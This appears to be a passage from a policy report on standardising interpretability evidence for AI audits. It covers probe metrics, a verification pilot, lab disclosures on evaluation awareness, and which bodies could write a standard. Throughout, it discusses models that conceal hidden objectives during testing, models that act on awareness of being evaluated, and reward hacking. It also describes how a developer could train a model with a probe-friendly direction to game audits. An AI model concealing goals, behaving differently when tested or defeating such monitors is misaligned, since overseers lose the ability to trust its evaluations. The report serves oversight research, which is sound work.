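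They give a formula for that last test. Specificity is the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour, divided by the sum of its effects on every behaviour tested. Suppose an operator removes a probe's direction, and the model's score for deception changes by 0.3, its score for politeness by 0.2 and its score for arithmetic by 0.1. The specificity is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Had the operator not tested politeness, it would have been 0.75. A procedure based on this formula would therefore have to name the other behaviours to test.

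Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of metrics is not the only correct one, that passing scores may lack a theoretical basis, and that running all the tests takes substantial resources. They call the framework a starting point for standardisation.

### A pilot with minimum scores

Seth and Sankarapu go further and include specific numbers in their proposal. Organisations such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Apollo already test some models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, mostly by examining outputs. Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to these arrangements: probes, activation patching, and comparisons of a model before and after training. Their pilot has six terms.

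| Term | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1. Form of the claim | The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a given context, such as refusing detailed help with making bioweapons. Test cases under the verifier's control must be able to settle the claim |
| P2. Three lines of evidence | Besides refusal statistics, the developer supplies a linear probe that predicts whether a prompt triggers the behaviour, a patching result that identifies components whose removal pushes refusals below a threshold, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged in safety training and not in pre-training |
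| P3. Minimum scores | The verifier or another independent body sets these in advance: a probe AUROC of at least 0.95 on held-out concealment scenarios, a removal effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and a positive before/after difference. The parties may agree on stricter scores but not on lower ones |
| P4. Secure reproduction | The verifier reproduces each result inside a trusted execution environment, hardware that keeps the weights and training data sealed. The verifier follows the developer's published code and logs any deviation |
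| P5. Compute budget | The parties fix it beforehand, for example at one day on an Nvidia H100 processor, and report how much they used |
| P6. Publication | The verifier publishes a structured report whether the results reproduce fully, partly or not at all |

Of the proposals, this is the closest to an operating procedure. P3 gives a value for the causal check, item 8 of the checklist. Under P1, the verifier chooses the test cases, so a developer could not improve its result by leaving out difficult ones. P6 prevents either party from hiding a failure.

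The minimum AUROC is weaker than it looks. Suppose a deception probe's scores follow a bell curve for honest answers and another of the same width for deceptive ones, with averages $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An AUROC of 0.95 requires $d \approx 2.33$. The threshold for 1% false alarms also lies 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average, which puts it right at the deceptive average. A probe that just passes would therefore miss half the deceptive answers. Apollo's probe, from which Seth and Sankarapu took their figure, caught at least 95% at the same false-alarm rate.

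Apollo was also testing for deception, while the example in P1 concerns refusing dangerous requests. A score that is hard to reach for one property may be easy to reach for another. The second minimum depends on which refusal rates are used to calculate the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 2 percentage points across repeated runs, removing a component needs to lower the refusal rate by only 3 points, but if it is 20 points across types of prompt, the rate needs to fall by 30.

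Under P4, the verifier follows the developer's code, so the two will probably get the same numbers, but the verifier also accepts the developer's choice of layer and tokens. In the invented heart-attack study, the auditors found the error only because they departed from the original method. The pilot would be stronger if the verifier had to try at least one alternative measure.

Even the claim form in P1 has a drawback, because it would exclude "The model has no hidden objectives" unless someone restated it as a claim that test cases can settle. Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence largely because tests of outputs cannot rule out hidden objectives. A model that conceals one throughout testing produces the same test results as a model that never had one. The pilot would produce better evidence about refusals first and leave the harder claim about hidden objectives for later.

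A verifier also could not yet run the whole pilot on the largest models. Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible in secure hardware for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Full patching at 405 billion parameters or more is not yet feasible there, and neither are comparisons that need the model from before safety training, which developers may not want to share.

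The pilot leaves out sparse autoencoders, and its suggested compute budget would hardly allow for them. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours for each one, so one day would cover two, enough for a single comparison between seeds.

### Shared tests and shared rules

Benchmarks settle some choices in practice because all their users work with the same tasks and scoring. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) provides standard tasks, matched prompts for interventions, metrics, and leaderboards with private test sets, according to Lan and colleagues. A private test set keeps researchers from tuning a method on the test data, a practice TS 4213 forbids for classifiers. InterpBench supplies 86 partly synthetic models with known circuits, so researchers can check whether a method finds the right mechanism.

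SAEBench is a benchmark specifically for sparse autoencoders. According to Barez and colleagues, it combines reconstruction scores with practical tasks, such as removing gender bias from a model. Two other benchmarks, RAVEL and AxBench, test how well methods locate concepts inside a model and steer the model towards them.

These benchmarks help a researcher choose a method, but an auditor needs to know how well a particular probe or autoencoder works on the audited model. A type of autoencoder may do well on SAEBench and still produce a deception latent that misses half the cases in another model. A procedure could require a good benchmark score first, but it would still need control data from the audited model.

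Security researchers are trying to standardise the rules for interpreting a model's activations. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reports that their project, GAVEL, breaks a threat into small elements such as "create content" and "personal information", detects each from the activations, and combines them in logical statements. The researchers aim to create an open collection of rules like those for Snort and YARA, tools that security teams use to detect attacks and malicious software.

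Two auditors could run the same GAVEL rule and get different results if their detectors differ. Suppose a rule raises an alarm when two elements are both present. If each element's detector independently catches 90% of real cases, the rule catches 81%, compared with 49% if each detector catches 70%. Sharing the rule therefore helps only if its users also share the detectors or agree on limits on the detectors' error rates.

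### What laboratories have disclosed

Laboratories already publish results from tools that read activations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports its safety tests, includes a measure of whether the model internally treats a situation as a test in a way that affects a real choice. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect the model's awareness of being tested to something it did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5.

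This disclosure is fairly informative because it gives the scale, the cut-off and comparable figures for earlier models. But cheema argues that confusing wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common the awareness is, and that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behaviour.

A reader would also need the judge's error rates. If $p$ is the true share of such transcripts, $h$ the share of them that the judge catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the reported share is

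$$r = hp + f(1-p)$$

Suppose the judge catches 80% of real cases. A reported share of 43% then means a true share of 47% if the false-alarm rate is 10%, but only 26% if it is 30%.

Anthropic's researchers have published more about how another tool, the natural language autoencoder, works. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues used it in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They found cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and checked their findings with independent methods.

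They also released the training code and trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can test the tool on those models. Independent checks matter because training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward a faithful description. A description could contain enough information to rebuild an activation and still mislead the reader.

### The case for waiting

The best reason to delay a standard is the poor performance of sparse autoencoders in some studies. Seth and Sankarapu cite several in which sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, or than random baselines, on practical tasks. Others found that steering with latents was fragile, or that automatically labelled latents detected deception poorly. If a standards body had chosen sparse autoencoders as the approved way to look inside a model, developers might now have to use the weaker tool.

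Researchers also disagree about whether anyone needs to break activations down into latents. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that most single neurons are understandable as they are and that the field misread the evidence for tangled ones. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested single neurons on safety tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

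The evidence therefore favours probes and other trained classifiers for detection. It doesn't settle whether sparse autoencoders are useful, because researchers mainly use them to find things they had not thought to look for. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called them a valuable tool and presented a new version of them.

Several explanations may also fit the same behaviour equally well, as Lan and colleagues note. Suppose two components of a model each detect dangerous requests, and either one is enough to trigger a refusal. The model refuses 90% of such requests. It still refuses 90% if a researcher removes either component, but only 10% if the researcher removes both. One auditor could report that the first component explains the refusals, and another could say the same of the second. Each could show that their component is sufficient by itself, but neither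 component is necessary. If a standard required auditors to name a single cause, both would have to overstate their results.

Tools also go out of date quickly. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which reads the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Other researchers soon developed an improved version called the R-lens. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that the J++ lens combined that improvement with a way to discard noisy data, and revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either predecessor. A procedure that prescribed the J-lens would have needed revision within the year.

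The largest laboratories have changed direction too. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more immediate problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team sees promise in tools that translate internal activity into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. AISI is similarly cautious, describing the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques as "poorly understood" in its *Technical primer* (2026).

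### The case for a minimum rule now

The best argument against waiting, from the same update by Lindsey, is that Anthropic already runs monitors in production that build on these tools. Google has also designed probes for deployed models. Companies have begun to sell interpretability tools, and one of them, Goodfire, has built probes that detect in real time when a model cheats on its task to earn a reward (*Models know when they're reward hacking*, 2026). People outside these companies will have to judge the results whether or not a standard exists.

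Demand for internal evidence is also likely to grow. Lindsey is concerned that developers will catch fewer problems by reading a model's answers and written reasoning, because more of its thinking happens without being put into words. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Regulators may therefore have to rely more on internal evidence just as the methods for obtaining it are changing fastest.

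Lan and colleagues answer the objection about pace by arguing that general approaches outlast particular tools, as good programming practice has outlasted many tools. They give activation patching, steering and circuit discovery as examples. Linear probes would fit as well, since researchers have used classifiers on activations for about a decade. The argument is less convincing for sparse autoencoders, given the dispute over whether anyone needs latents. Lan and colleagues also warn that if the field waits, its studies may become too numerous and varied to organise.

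Most of the case for waiting concerns rules that prescribe a method or a passing score, rather than rules about what to report. Lan and colleagues cite a reporting precedent from biology, MIAME (Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment), which dates from 2001. It sets out the minimum that researchers must report about experiments with microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret, reproduce and compare them. Laboratories can adopt a better technique and still report the same kinds of information.

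A similar rule for probes could require the operator to report every choice under items 1 to 7 of the checklist, from the model version to the error rates. An operator who switched to a better kind of probe would still report the same items. For the lenses, the operator would only have to report which version produced the result.

In the invented audit of a million messages, such a rule would have given the regulator one report based on "office messages" and another based on "office messages and stories". The regulator could then have asked for a test on stories before acting on either report. The rule would not have stopped Auditor B from leaving stories out of the control data, but it would have been a real improvement for little effort, because each auditor already had the information.

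MIAME is a limited precedent. Lan and colleagues don't present evidence that it made microarray results more reproducible, and a complete report can still describe a bad experiment. Detailed disclosure could also help a developer game the test. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a developer could train a model to contain a direction that a probe detects easily but that doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The full training and control texts might therefore have to go to the verifier in confidence, with a summary for the public.

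On balance, it is not too early to set a reporting rule for probes. The method is simple, laboratories already rely on it, and researchers have measured how much several of the choices matter. Passing scores should wait for results from something like the pilot. Seth and Sankarapu would revise their position if such pilots showed, within two or three years, that internal evidence is no better than good output tests at separating well-behaved models from sophisticated misaligned ones.

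A standard should not yet prescribe a design for sparse autoencoders or a minimum level of agreement between seeds. But it could require anyone who offers a latent as evidence to report how many training runs they did, in how many of them the latent reappeared, and how a partly random autoencoder scored on the same test. An auditor who did only one run and had no baseline would have to disclose that, and the regulator could then take it into account when weighing the finding.

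## Who could write the missing standard, and how long would it take?

SC 42 is the obvious body to write a standard for probes, because its working group on trustworthiness (WG 3) wrote TS 6254. But that document took four and a half years. Other bodies could work faster, though most have less authority or closer ties to the companies a standard would help to audit.

### How an SC 42 document comes about

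In May 2026, ISO (2026) announced a single set of rules for all ISO and IEC committees, in force from 5 October. Under these rules, which ISO/IEC (2026) set out in full, a technical specification goes through up to five steps:

1. **Proposal.** The proposer fills in a form, justifies the project, nominates a project leader and supplies a first draft or at least an outline.
2. **Ballot.** The committee's participating countries vote over twelve weeks, or eight if the chair shortens the period. Two-thirds of those voting must approve. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of the approving countries must also nominate experts to do the work.
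3. **Working group.** The experts write and revise the text until they reach a consensus.
4. **Committee draft.** Countries have eight to sixteen weeks to comment, and the committee has to respond to every comment. A technical specification can skip this step.
5. **Final vote.** Countries vote over eight weeks, and two-thirds of those voting must approve. If the committee then makes technical changes, it has to hold another vote.

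A proposal can come from a national body such as BSI or ANSI, from another committee, or from an outside organisation with "category A" liaison status, which can take part in the committee's work but not vote. The proposer has to explain how the project fits the committee's business plan, but ISO (2026) describes departures from the plan as "not an obstacle to approval".

A proposed project can fail at its first ballot. In October 2024, WG 3 wanted a technical specification on assessing the reliability of AI systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that SC 42 agreed to hold a twelve-week ballot, although Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States objected and Brazil, Germany and Luxembourg abstained. Those objections concerned only whether to hold the ballot. If 24 countries vote on a project, nine votes against, each with a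 reason, are enough to stop it.

### Four and a half years for TS 6254

| Date | Stage of TS 6254 | Months since registration |
|---|---|---|
| 11 February 2021 | Project registered | 0 |
| 16 June 2023 | Committee draft | 28 |
| 15 August 2023 | Committee-draft ballot closed | 30 |
| 3 March 2025 | Final draft | 49 |
| 5 September 2025 | Publication | 55 |

The committee-draft ballot, which ISO/IEC closed in August 2023, took only two of the 55 months. Most of the time passed either before the committee draft existed or between that ballot and the date on ISO/IEC's final draft, so shorter ballots would have made little difference. A proposer with a nearly complete text could save much more time, if the experts accept the text.

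TS 6254 came out almost ten months after ISO/IEC's due date of 11 November 2024. Under the new rules, ISO/IEC might have cancelled it. They now cancel any project that doesn't reach its final vote within 36 months, and only International Standards can get an extension, which can last up to a year. TS 6254 would have reached the 36-month limit in February 2024, and ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 still listed it as a committee draft two months later.

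A specification for probes would cover a much narrower subject than TS 6254, which ISO/IEC wrote to describe existing methods of every kind for a wide range of readers. But agreeing on a rule for using a method is harder than describing the method, and each country could object to a particular false-alarm limit.

ISO/IEC's 36-month limit excludes time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try out the same draft method. This exception would be valuable here. Suppose five laboratories follow a draft procedure for probes on the same open-weight model and measure false-alarm rates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 3.8%. The fifth laboratory probably made a choice that the draft left open, such as using different control data. The working group could then add a rule for that choice and repeat the test.

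NIST published the final report on its four principles thirteen months after the August 2020 draft. TS 6254 took about twice as long, 27 months, to go from committee draft to publication. These periods are comparable because neither includes writing the draft. NIST could decide for itself which comments to accept, whereas SC 42 needed agreement among countries.

### Could SC 42 add probes to TS 6254?

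SC 42 will have to review TS 6254 by the end of 2030. From May 2027, ISO and IEC will give each document a "stability date", the year until which they expect it to remain unchanged. For a first edition, this can be at most five years away. The ISO/IEC catalogue shows no stability date for TS 6254, and SC 42 could choose one earlier than 2030.

SC 42 could also start an amendment at any time. An amendment opens only part of a document to comment, so countries could not use it to reargue the rest. A description of probes and sparse autoencoders would fit the current scope, which covers methods and guidance on where they apply. Adding binding steps for running a probe would arguably widen that scope, and SC 42 would then need a two-thirds vote to begin.

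A separate specification seems better than an amendment to the catalogue of methods, because a few added pages would hardly have room for the first nine items of the checklist. ISO/IEC also publish at most two separate amendments to a document before requiring a new edition, which is awkward for a subject that changes every year. They let a committee set up a maintenance agency for documents that need frequent changes. Such an agency could, for example, update a list of approved test sets for deception probes.

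The quickest option is to adopt a text someone else has already published. SC 42's chair can put an outside document to an eight-week ballot as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), the same type of document as the car safety specification ISO/PAS 8800, and a simple majority is enough to approve it. A PAS can contain requirements, but it lasts at most six years before ISO/IEC convert it into another type of document or withdraw it. That limit suits tools that may soon be out of date. ISO and IEC also have a new process for adopting outside documents as full International Standards, but a method for probes is probably not settled enough for that.

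### The candidates

The body that writes the standard needs access to model activations, people who know probes and sparse autoencoders, and independence from the developers. It also needs to work reasonably quickly. Legal weight matters too, but another body can add it later.

| Candidate | Access to activations | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Legal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 42, WG 3 | Through its experts' employers, or open-weight models | Broad, in trustworthiness | Countries vote, but experts may work for developers | Up to 36 months before the final vote | Voluntary unless a law or contract refers to the text |
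| NIST and CAISSI | Open-weight models | Strong in measurement and evaluation | A public body, but subject to the administration's priorities | Thirteen months from draft to final for the four principles | Voluntary |
| IEEE | None of its own | Broad, in engineering | Depends on who joins the project | Unclear; no standard yet from P2976 | Voluntary |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | None of its own | Short of experts | National bodies and public enquiries | Slow, though it can now skip the final vote | Strongest, for high-risk systems in the EU |
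| Government AI institutes and their network | Some models before release, mostly outputs | Strong in testing advanced models | Public, but dependent on developers' cooperation | Under six months from NIST's draft to joint guidance | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Its members own the models | Very strong | Weak | Potentially fast | None |
| MLCommons | Open-weight models | Strong in benchmarks | Mixed, with many industry members | Potentially fast | None, but it may be able to propose SC 42 projects |
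| Research community | Open-weight models | Very strong | Mixed | Fast to draft, with no fixed end | None |

**SC 42** has the advantage of international recognition, but its working group WG 3 has shown little sign of taking up these tools. The preliminary projects that SC 42 listed for WG 3 in late 2024 included labels for trustworthy AI and a way to describe the conditions in which a system may operate, but none concerned interpretability tools. Companies can also take part in the drafting, even though countries cast the votes. China leads 29 projects on basic AI standards in ISO and IEC, and its market regulator organised leading companies and research institutes to head them, according to the Chinese news report *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准* (付, 2026).

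NIST's "zero drafts" pilot, announced in March 2025, is designed for this kind of gap. A zero draft is a thorough proposal for a standard that NIST writes before any standards body begins work. NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and revises the text, then submits it to a standards body for the formal process. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, NIST's head of AI standards, says the project responds to demand for some standards as soon as possible and for a very wide range of experts to help write them.

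The pilot covers two topics, and neither will produce a procedure for probes. The first is documentation of datasets and models. NIST published that draft in July 2026, sixteen months after announcing the project, and took comments until 16 September, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The second is the testing of AI systems, but NIST has said that this draft "will not focus on specific TEVV methods". NIST's original list had two other topics, terminology and the risks of synthetic content, which the pilot does not cover.

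NIST is still inviting suggestions for later topics, which should be well defined and "mature enough for standardization". A reporting rule for probes could qualify, but a design for sparse autoencoders probably could not. CAISI, NIST's centre for advanced AI, could supply people who already evaluate open-weight models. However, the pilot may not continue, and a standards body could still change or reject any text it produces.

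**IEEE** runs a certification programme for ethical criteria, which IEEE SA's *IEEE CertifAIEd* presents as a mark of trustworthy AI. A similar programme could check whether operators follow a standard for probes. But IEEE's explainability project, P2976, has not yet led to an approved standard, so there is little reason to expect IEEE to produce one for probes quickly.

JTC 21 could give a standard the most legal weight, but a procedure for probes on general-purpose models would only partly fit its human oversight draft. It would make more sense for JTC 21 to cite a finished procedure than to write one.

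**The government AI institutes** seem the best choice to write a first draft. They have tested advanced models, and their international network has shown it can agree on a technical text quickly. Its benchmark guidance appeared less than six months after the NIST draft it built on. The institutes' main weakness is that their access depends on developers' cooperation. A draft based only on open-weight models might miss problems that arise in a developer's own systems.

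**Industry groups** could fill that gap. The Frontier Model Forum is an association of leading AI developers, whose staff can record activations that outsiders cannot see. But its members would be writing the rules for their own audits. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, is a somewhat better fit for shared test sets. SC 42 approved a category A liaison with it in October 2024, which allows it to propose a project itself.

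**The research community** knows the tools best and could start at once. Lan and colleagues prefer open guidelines with public evidence to rules from "potentially corruptible authorities". Their concern is reasonable, but researchers have interests too, and six of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with the company Martian. An open platform also has no final vote, so nobody can declare a version finished. Its guidelines would be more useful as evidence for a formal draft than as the standard itself.

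### Is anyone working on it?

No public standards project or proposal from 2026 appears to name probes, activations or interpretability tools, although ISO's monthly lists of new work could include one. The nearest is Singapore's proposal for ISO/IEC 42119-8, which covers benchmarking and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) for generative AI. Testers can do both using only a model's outputs. According to InDiplomacy (2026), Singapore announced the proposal on 20 April, at the start of an SC 42 meeting there.

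ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the committee above SC 42, planned a survey from 29 June to 21 August asking its groups and national bodies about possible future standards. The survey was another opportunity to suggest this subject, and its results could still lead to a project.

If work began in January 2027, an ISO/IEC document might appear in 2029 or 2030. If NIST or the institutes' network took 16 months to publish a first draft, as with the zero draft on documentation, and another 13 to finalise it, as with the four principles, an eight-week PAS ballot would bring the total to 31 months, or August 2029. The ordinary route could take three months for the first ballot, 36 to reach the final vote and two for the vote itself, for a total of 41 months, or June 2030. Neither total includes final editing or the delay from a failed ballot.

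Operators could use the first draft as voluntary guidance before the standard was finished. The draft would appear in about May 2028, or perhaps sooner if the network worked as quickly as it did on benchmarks.

### Too few experts

Lauriane Aufrant, a researcher at the French institute Inria, convenes a standards working group. In *Lauriane Aufrant*, a StandICT.eu profile of funded standards work, Aufrant writes that as the deadlines for the AI Act standards approached, the pool of experts in Europe seemed too small for the "diverse needs" in the European Commission's request. Small companies were also under-represented. Aufrant responded by recruiting more widely and running introductory sessions for newcomers. StandICT.eu funds fellowships for people who do standards work.

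This is one participant's account, and people describing funded work have some reason to stress the need for it. Still, the shortage would plausibly be worse for probes. More than 250 experts were due at the Singapore meeting, so SC 42 can attract people. But it needs some who have trained a probe and seen it fail, and they may have little reason to spend years in committee meetings.

A narrow project would not need many experts. The European request covers a whole law, while a specification for probes needs experts from only five countries. If fewer countries have them, SC 42 can ask the technical management board, which oversees the committees, for permission to proceed. A working group can also invite a specialist to two meetings as a guest. Contributing through NIST takes even less effort, because a researcher can comment on a zero draft by email without joining a committee. A small group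 would still have to write the text, but it could consist of a few institute staff whose employers pay them to do it.

### Experts who work for the companies under audit

Many of the people who know probes and sparse autoencoders best work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. They could unintentionally favour a procedure that suits their employer. For example, an engineer whose company always tests its probes on office messages may see no need for control data that include fiction.

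ISO/IEC's rules offer some protection against conflicts of interest. Experts whom a country appoints to a working group act "in a personal capacity", and countries, not companies, cast the votes. Anyone involved in a project must also disclose any patents they know affect it. But acting in a personal capacity mainly means that an expert does not speak for the country. An employer who pays the expert's salary and travel costs still has an interest in the result. ISO also has a code of ethics, but it cannot make up for a working group in which nearly everyone works for a developer.

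Company researchers should help write the standard, because they have seen how probes behave in deployed products. They could explain which settings affect the results, while people without a stake in the outcome choose the control data and the limits. Seth and Sankarapu propose a similar arrangement for the minimum scores in their pilot.

Interlaboratory tests would also help. If a company's preferred setting gives unstable results in four independent laboratories, the working group can reject it without having to judge anyone's motives. Laboratories can already run such tests on open-weight models. For the most capable closed models, the developer would have to give the laboratories access to the activations.
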